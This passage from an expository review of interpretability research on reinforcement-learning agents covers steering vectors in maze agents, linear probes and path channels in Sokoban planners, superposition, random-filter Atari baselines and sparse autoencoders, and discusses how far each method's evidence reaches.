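Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector during play made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. In many mazes, the agent behaved as if the cheese were hidden, though in a few it did not. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This would be expected if the vector mainly encodes the cheese's position and not the walls.

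Adding the vector did not make the agent seek the cheese more, possibly because the network already represents cheese at that spot and a stronger signal does not change the agent's decision. Negative results therefore also need careful interpretation, since an intervention can fail in one direction even when the feature affects the agent's behavior.

### Probing a Sokoban agent for plans

A cheese channel represents something visible in the frame, but a network can also contain features that represent what the agent will do later. Two studies from 2025 looked for such features in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level impossible to solve.

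Both studies examine a type of network called DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent convolutional layers with 32 channels each, and it runs all three layers three times before every move. A recurrent layer receives its own earlier activations as part of its input, so the network has a memory. Each channel's map is as large as the board, so every square has its own activation in every channel. The training is model-free, meaning nobody gave the agent a simulator for trying out moves in advance.

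Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The researchers can determine the right answers only after the episode, from what the agent did.

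They trained linear probes to predict these answers from the network's activations. The simplest probe takes the 32 activations g at one square and calculates a score w · g for each of the five answers, using a separate list w of 32 learned weights for each answer. It predicts the answer with the highest score. This probe has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, so it can't do much calculation. Another version also takes the activations of the surrounding 3×3 squares.

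The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of an answer and raises few false alarms. The table gives the average F1 over the five answers, calculated from their results for each answer. For comparison, they trained probes on the same squares of the board instead of the network's activations.

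| What the probe predicts | Squares it uses | From the network's three layers | From the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | 1 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next approach | 3×3 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box | 1 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box | 3×3 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

The activations at a single square predict future moves much better than the visible contents of that square do. The full board already contains everything needed to work out a good move. The network combines information from distant parts of the board and stores the resulting plan at the relevant square. Using 3×3 squares improves the predictions only slightly, which also suggests that most of the relevant information is at the square itself.

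A probe can succeed by using information that the agent never uses. To test for this, Bush and colleagues used the probes' weights to change the agent's plan. Adding w, the probe's weights for a given answer, to the activations g at a square raises the probe's score for that answer, because (g + w) · w = g · w + ‖w‖². If the agent uses the same direction in its activations, its behaviour should change too.

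The researchers built 400 levels with a short and a long route. In 200 of them the routes were for the agent to walk to the boxes, and in the other 200 they were for it to push a box. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers added the "never" weights at the squares of the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

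| Layer | Walking route, trained probe | Walking route, random weights | Pushing route, trained probe | Pushing route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

In the control, random weights sent the agent along the long route in about 30% of cases in five of the six comparisons. For the walking routes, results varied greatly among the five sets of random weights, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some sets must have diverted the agent often and others hardly at all. Disrupting the activations along the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The clearest evidence for the pushing plan therefore comes from the third layer, where random weights rarely sent the agent along the long route.

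The effect also depended on the strength of the change. Multiplying w by a small number hardly changed the plan, and with a large number the success rate fell again. The researchers attribute the fall to activations outside the network's normal range. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar problem with synthesised images, so a very strong intervention can be as hard to interpret as a very strong activation.

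Bush and colleagues also used the method to improve the agent's play. They designed 200 levels in which pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor that the agent still needs. Without extra time, the agent failed all of them. By adding the weights for stepping into the corridor or pushing the box out of the way, they could make it solve levels that it otherwise always failed. Random damage is unlikely to explain this result, because it would have to produce a whole correct solution.

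### Channels that store planned moves

The probes combine all 32 channels of a layer, so they don't show whether individual channels have a clear meaning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) inspected all 96 channels of another DRC agent and found that many of them do have one. A "right" channel, for example, is active at the squares from which the agent will later push a box right. If the agent plans to push a box down twice and then right twice, two squares are active in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel.

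They assigned 20 channels to box movements, 10 to agent movements and 29 to combinations of directions, and call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight represent the agent's next action, eight mainly represent the positions of objects such as targets, and 21 have no clear meaning. Some path channels mainly represent moves in the next ten steps, and others represent moves further ahead, so the network can store two plans for one square, such as a push to the right now and a push down later.

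To test the division, they erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recalculate those channels from the latest observation. This removes the memory without holding the channels at an unnatural value for the rest of the calculation. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

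They then edited channels at 10,000 moments of play to try to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. The scores are the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| What the researchers edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels that send the next action to the output | 99.7 |
| Channels that mark the next action at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
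| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Box movement, using a probe | 82.5 |
| Agent movement, using a probe | 20.7 |

The first two results are roughly as expected, because these channels lie just before the output. The box-movement scores are more informative because they concern the plan itself. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower scores of the agent-movement channels to the test including moments when the agent was pushing a box, since these channels matter only when it is not.

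The probes did worse than direct edits, by about 4 percentage points for box movement and by more than 30 for agent movement. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which help it predict but have little effect on the agent when changed. Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which channels carry out a function.

Once the researchers had labelled the channels, they could also interpret some of the filters that connect them. One group extends a planned path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Others make the channels for different directions suppress each other, so that only one route stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally dropped one within a few steps. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero,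 both routes remained active.

This account also suggested a way to improve the agent's performance on larger boards. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, and on larger ones the activations faded as a path grew longer. It could solve zigzag levels up to 15×15. After the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plans by 1.2, it could solve them up to 25×25. Larger factors could make the plans unstable, and the agent then got stuck on wrong paths.

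Four more networks with different random starting weights developed similar channels and filters. An automatic procedure, which labelled a channel if it predicted a type of move well enough, found 28 to 36 movement channels in each network. Its labels only partly matched the manual labels for the first network (F1 score of 73.7%), so these counts are approximate. Taufeeque and colleagues also list behaviour they can't yet explain, such as how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Their evidence comes from one type of network and one game.

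### Why an optimised image may not show a planned move

A coin has a fixed appearance, so an image that excites a coin channel could in principle contain a coin. A planned push to the right has no appearance of its own, since the square where it will happen may be empty floor and nothing in the frame marks it. The agent plans the push because of where the box, the target and the walls are, and these can be arranged in many ways.

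Suppose a channel is active at the fourth square of an eight-square row because the agent will push a box right from there. On a straight route, the box can start on the second, third or fourth square, since the agent needs room to stand behind it, and the target can be on any of the last four squares. That gives 3 × 4 = 12 arrangements, and routes with turns or boards with different walls add more. Activation maximisation might find one of these arrangements, or a mixture of several that could never occur in the game. A viewer would see boxes and targets and might label the channel an object detector.

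Measurements by Taufeeque and colleagues support this concern. They tried to predict each channel's activations from a weighted sum of the positions of the agent, floor, boxes and targets. The correlation with the real activations was below 20% for every channel. When they added the agent's future moves, the average correlation for box-movement channels rose to 66.4%. The low figure is surprising for the channels that are supposed to represent targets, because target positions were included in the sum, so the details of this comparison deserve checking. A weighted sum also can't capture how walls and boxes combine to determine a route. The channels could therefore still depend on the board, although the result shows that they are not simple detectors of visible objects.

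Memory creates a further difficulty because one frame can produce different activations, depending on how long the network has been processing it. Bush and colleagues made their agent wait for five steps at the start of each level, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers. The board did not change, but the plan that the probes recovered better predicted what the agent later did. An image synthesised for a single run would not capture this change, so the search would also have to cover a sequence of frames or the stored activations.

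In some of the DRC's path channels, a strongly negative activation marks the planned move, so maximising such a channel would search for boards where the move is not planned. Some maps are also shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so a viewer might look for the cause in the wrong place.

These difficulties are inferences from how the channels behave, and neither Sokoban study tested them by synthesising images. Recorded frames share some of these limitations, since frames that excite a "push right" channel may have little in common visually. They are much more useful when each is shown with the moves that followed it. A researcher could also compare pairs of boards that look the same around one square but lead the agent to push a box from that square in different directions.

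## Whether one filter stands for one concept

The CoinRun agent still avoided many buzzsaws after the direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle" was removed, and in the maze agent eleven channels tracked the cheese. A label such as "buzzsaw detector" suggests that one filter represents one concept, which can be wrong in three ways. One filter may respond to several concepts, making its channel polysemantic. One concept may be spread over several filters, so that no single filter represents it completely. Or a filter may respond to something that people would not name as a concept, such as a mixture of edges and colours that is useful only to the next layer.

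### Three features in two channels

Superposition can cause both of the first two failures. *Toy Models of Superposition* defines it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, and studies it in small networks trained on artificial data. Superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two sparse features rarely occur together.

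Suppose a layer has only two channels, A and B, but the next layer needs to distinguish coins, buzzsaws and enemies.

| What is at the position | A | B | Coin unit: ReLU(A − B) | Buzzsaw unit: ReLU(B − A) | Enemy unit: ReLU(A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Enemy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin touching a buzzsaw | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

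The three units recover all three features from two channels, except in the last row, where they miss both objects and indicate an enemy that isn't there. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this kind of error interference. If coins and buzzsaws each occupy 1% of positions independently, they coincide at one position in 10,000. A network that did not represent enemies, so that each channel held only one feature, would make an error wherever an enemy appeared, which could be one position in 100. Sharing the channels would then cause fewer errors.

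Channel A is polysemantic because coins and enemies excite it equally, and the network's representation of enemies is spread over both channels. Game frames that excite A would show both coins and enemies, while a synthesised image might show only one of them. Disabling A would make the network miss coins and mistake enemies for buzzsaws, so even an intervention would confuse someone who had labelled A a coin detector.

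*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when features outnumber neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Polysemantic units can also have causes other than a shortage of neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites earlier work in which noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activity, produced them. Even a large network that plays a simple game could therefore have channels with mixed meanings.

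Convolutional channels can also represent more than one concept without interference when the concepts appear in different parts of the image. In CoinRun, for example, the coin direction also responds to the speed display, which is in a corner where coins never appear.

### Evidence from trained agents

The best evidence that a single filter can stand for a single concept comes from an agent trained to play CoinRun. *Understanding RL Vision* used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to find directions that detect objects in the game. Most of these directions lay close to single channels, which would be surprising if every concept were spread evenly across many channels.

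A match between NMF directions and channels does not rule out superposition. With two directions, NMF factorises the table above exactly into channels A and B, because the enemy's activations (1, 1) are the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions match the channels even though both channels are polysemantic. The CoinRun factorisation reduced 32 channels to 16 directions, so it could not have revealed more features than channels.

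When the team removed the buzzsaw direction from the network, the agent did not collide with enemies more often. The direction therefore seems fairly specific to buzzsaws, although it represents only part of the network's information about them.

The main report of features spread across filters concerns evolved Atari agents. Such and colleagues watched these agents' activations during play and found no specialised submarine channel like the one in Ape-X, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the evolved agents and Ape-X played differently.

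A2C is a useful control for this because it learns from gradients, as Ape-X does, but in *Seaquest* it settled on the same poor strategy as the evolved agents. When Such and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the algorithm behind a game frame, it often confused A2C and the two evolutionary methods with one another. In a map of the console's memory states, A2C and the evolution strategy also occupied similar regions, with Ape-X elsewhere. If A2C has a submarine channel and the evolved agents don't, their behaviour cannot explain the difference. Such and colleagues do not report this comparison.

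Researchers could also measure this rather than judge it by eye, because the console's memory records the submarine's position. They could predict that position from the best single channel, then from all 64 channels together. Similar accuracy would suggest a local feature, while much higher accuracy from all 64 would suggest a distributed one.

Dai and colleagues disabled each convolutional channel in the robot-arm agents in turn and measured how often the arm still reached its target. Removing one channel hardly affected the Fetch agents but had more varied effects on the Jaco agents, where a few first-layer channels mattered a great deal. The researchers had expected training with randomised visuals to make the channels more redundant, but the results did not support this. The small effects in Fetch are ambiguous, since a channel may be dispensable because others carry the same information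 or because the task doesn't need it.

### What the entanglement score measures

Dai and colleagues also reported that randomised training made representations more "entangled", but their score does not measure whether concepts were mixed within filters.

They recorded a layer's activations under different test conditions, such as the ordinary scene, a scene with a yellow sphere and a scene with dimmer light. They then used t-SNE, a method that places similar lists of numbers close together on a plane, to turn each set of activations into a point x. The score asks whether a point's neighbours come from the same condition as the point itself. For point n it is

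log Σ exp(−‖xₙ − x_b‖²/T) − log Σ exp(−‖xₙ − x_a‖²/T),

where b runs over all other points, a runs only over the other points from the same condition, and T sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. The entanglement score is the average over all points.

When T = 1 and a point has one neighbour from its own condition and one from another, both at a squared distance of 1, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the neighbour from the other condition moves to a squared distance of 5, the score falls to log(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.02. A high score therefore means the conditions overlap.

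The table gives the scores for agents without joint readings. The recurrent layer is the one that carries information from earlier frames.

| Robot | Randomised training | First convolutional | Second convolutional | Fully connected | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | No | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Fetch | Yes | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Jaco | No | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
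| Jaco | Yes | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Randomised training raised the score in every layer, and scores generally increased with depth. Dai and colleagues interpret this as invariance, meaning that the network's activations depend less on lighting, distracting objects and other details irrelevant to the task. They list T as 0, which leaves the formula undefined, so the scores are more useful for comparing these agents than as absolute quantities.

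A layer can be invariant to an object even when each of its filters responds to a single concept. If one channel responded only to the red target and no other channel responded at all, the layer's activations would be the same with or without a yellow sphere. The two conditions would overlap completely, so the entanglement would be high. The result therefore does not show that randomised training spreads concepts over filters or mixes several concepts in one filter.

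### Atari agents with random filters

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 preprint by Scott Norton, provides the clearest case of filters without learned concepts. Norton kept the standard Atari network's convolutional filters at their random initial weights and trained only the later layers. The first trained layer has 64 units, each receiving all 3,136 activations of the third convolutional layer.

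Norton counted a unit as active if its average activation exceeded 0.01. The table compares six *Pong* agents trained with the same settings. As training went on, the game more often repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, which prevents an agent from relying on a memorised sequence. *Pong* scores range from −21 to +21.

| Convolutional filters | Active units in the next layer | Average score |
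|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 of 64 | +14.1 |
| Random | 7 of 64 | +18.4 |
| Random | 11 of 64 | +18.7 |
| Trained | 64 of 64 | +14.4 |
| Trained | 64 of 64 | +20.6 |
| Trained | 64 of 64 | +20.5 |

Disabling the active units reduced every agent's score to −21. With random filters, keeping only the active units preserved nearly all of the agent's ability.

These runs are a selected group, because only about three of 20 sets of random filters passed an early screening under this training scheme. Trained filters weren't reliable in this software either, and only two of 14 runs with them reached expert scores. In a second implementation, four of 16 sets of random filters led to learning. With a different initialisation of the output layer, four of 15 did, and none of those four had succeeded before. Success therefore depended on the course of training as well as on the filters.

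According to the preprint's abstract, one to three active units are enough for *Pong* without repeated actions, but the detailed results for that setting list three to eight. The runs with only one or two active units came from the second implementation, with repeated actions, and scored between −0.9 and −11.5. The general finding that few units are active holds either way, but the lowest unit counts do not describe expert play.

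In *Pong* without repeated actions, agents with random filters needed about 45 to 125 million steps to reach a positive score, while agents with trained filters needed fewer than 5 million. In *Breakout* with repeated actions, agents with random filters scored between 26 and 130, compared with 298 for an agent with trained filters. Learned filters therefore seem to matter more in some games than in others.

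Training never adjusted the random filters to detect a ball, but the next layer could extract what it needed by combining their responses. Information about the ball was presumably spread over many channels. Each unit in the next layer can draw on all 64 third-layer channels, so many filters could have mattered even though few units were active.

The result means that a claim about a learned filter needs evidence about that filter. Trained filters may still represent concepts. A network can learn a ball detector even if it doesn't need one, and the faster learning with trained filters suggests that training changes them in useful ways.

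An agent can sometimes play without using the screen. In *Freeway*, one agent with random filters scored 21.1 with no active units in either fully connected layer. It had learned to keep moving up regardless of what was on the screen, so labels for its filters would not have explained how it played.

### Random filters as a baseline

A random filter may still look interpretable. *Pong* shows little except two paddles, a ball and the score, so the patches that activate almost any filter most strongly are likely to contain one of them. If random filters receive labels such as "ball" as often as trained ones do, the labels mostly reflect what is on the screen.

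Researchers could apply this baseline to the submarine channel. Such and colleagues saved the networks they trained themselves, including Ape-X, both before and after training. The test could work as follows:

1. Pass the same recorded frames from the trained agent through the trained network and 19 untrained networks with the same layout.
2. For each third-layer channel, calculate how often its strongest activation falls on the submarine.
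3. Take the best of the 64 channels in each network and compare the 20 results.

Choosing the best channel in every network matters because a search through 64 channels can find a good match by chance. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a one in 20 chance of ranking first. Using the same frames for every network also prevents differences in play from affecting the comparison.

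A further control could keep the first two trained layers but randomise the third. If the third layer's channels still followed the submarine almost as well, the first two layers would account for most of the tracking. Another control could shuffle the weights within each trained filter, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement.

Human ratings would also benefit from comparison with an untrained network. In CoinRun, raters judged some features interpretable even in agents trained on few levels. Rating an untrained network's features would show whether these agents had learned any interpretable features or whether raters give similar scores to random ones. If a random filter passes the test, its label may still describe what it responds to, but passing is not evidence that an agent learned the concept.

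### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie in combinations of channels, researchers need a way to find the combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. For activations x, a common version computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ + c,

where W, b and c are learned, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

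‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity.

In the two-channel example, a sparse autoencoder could use the coin, buzzsaw and enemy units from the table as features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Reconstructing an enemy from the coin and buzzsaw directions gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ, while using the enemy direction reduces it to √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours the enemy feature that NMF with two directions missed. The autoencoder still cannot separate an enemy from a coin touching a buzzsaw, because their activations are identical.

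*Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2025), a student conference presentation, applied this method to DQN agents that play *Ms. Pac-Man*. These autoencoders kept only the K largest features for each input and set the others to zero. Some features were interpretable. One responded to a group of similar game states and encouraged the agent to move in certain directions while discouraging others.

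Many features were dead, meaning they were never active. The agents whose autoencoders had the fewest dead features played worse, although in language models fewer dead features usually indicate a better result. Across 24 agents, the best players consistently had about 400 to 550 live features. DuPlessie suggests that this may be roughly the number the game requires, but lists other possible explanations, including a bias against superposition and autoencoders that fail to generalise.

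The agents' analysed layer has 512 units, close to the number of live features. There is therefore little sign that the layer has many more features than units, but this isn't strong evidence against superposition, because a badly trained autoencoder can also have dead features. The relationship between play and dead features was also moderate (R² = 0.33). The 512 units appear to belong to the fully connected layer, so the result provides little information about single convolutional filters. To study those, researchers could train an autoencoder on the channel activations at each position, the same data that the CoinRun team used for NMF.

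*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that plays a game with hidden rules. It compares features with concepts chosen in advance, such as the shape the agent selects and the bucket it chooses. This is more objective than looking at a feature's strongest examples and then naming it. However, the autoencoder was also trained to predict the agent's action preferences, so some agreement with concepts about actions is expected.

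*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to policies that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one policy, OpenVLA, the share of live features fell from 94% in the first layer to between 3% and 8% in the deeper layers examined. Replacing the activations of one deep layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction reduced the robot's success rate from 68% to 35%. The reconstruction captured 99.5% of the activations' variance, so the small part it omitted evidently mattered. Another policy, π0.5, kept a success rate of at least 95% under the same treatment.

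Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, kept a feature's name only if it remained accurate on new episodes. When they held individual OpenVLA features at a high value, the robot moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 motion concepts. An earlier study had concluded that most such features were memorised, meaning that they responded only to a narrow set of scenes. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result came from averaging activations over each frame and naming features by hand. Their test of names on new episodes would be easy to apply to filters in game agents.

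### Clusters of game states

Another approach is to look for groups of similar situations instead of features. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, did this for four games from Procgen, a collection that has randomly generated levels and includes a version of CoinRun. They added a module that turns an agent's features into points on a plane and assigns each point to the nearest of several learned centres. Game states assigned to the same centre form a cluster.

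A t-SNE map of nearly 25,000 CoinRun states from an ordinary agent showed no clear clusters, while an agent with an added module had distinct ones. Fifteen people watched clips grouped by cluster and rated three statements about how interpretable the groups were, on a scale from 1 to 5. All three statements averaged above 4 in *Ninja* and *Jumper*, but only one did in *FruitBot*.

The module probably created part of this structure. Zhang and colleagues explain that training it with the agent draws states in the same cluster closer together and also affects the agent's own features. The agent also receives the cluster number as an input. The clusters therefore show that an agent can organise game states into groups that people understand, but not that an ordinary agent does so to the same degree. The absence of clusters in the ordinary agent's map is also uncertain evidence, because the t-SNE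 maps changed considerably with the random seed and the number of states. Dai and colleagues calculated their entanglement scores from t-SNE maps as well, so repeating those calculations with several seeds would be useful.

A cluster may group states in which the agent is approaching a ledge, even if the ledges differ in colour and position. Unlike a filter label, it does not link the ledge to a particular filter, so it does not show which filters detect the ledge or whether one filter does so alone. Researchers could investigate this by disabling filters one at a time and checking which states move to another cluster.
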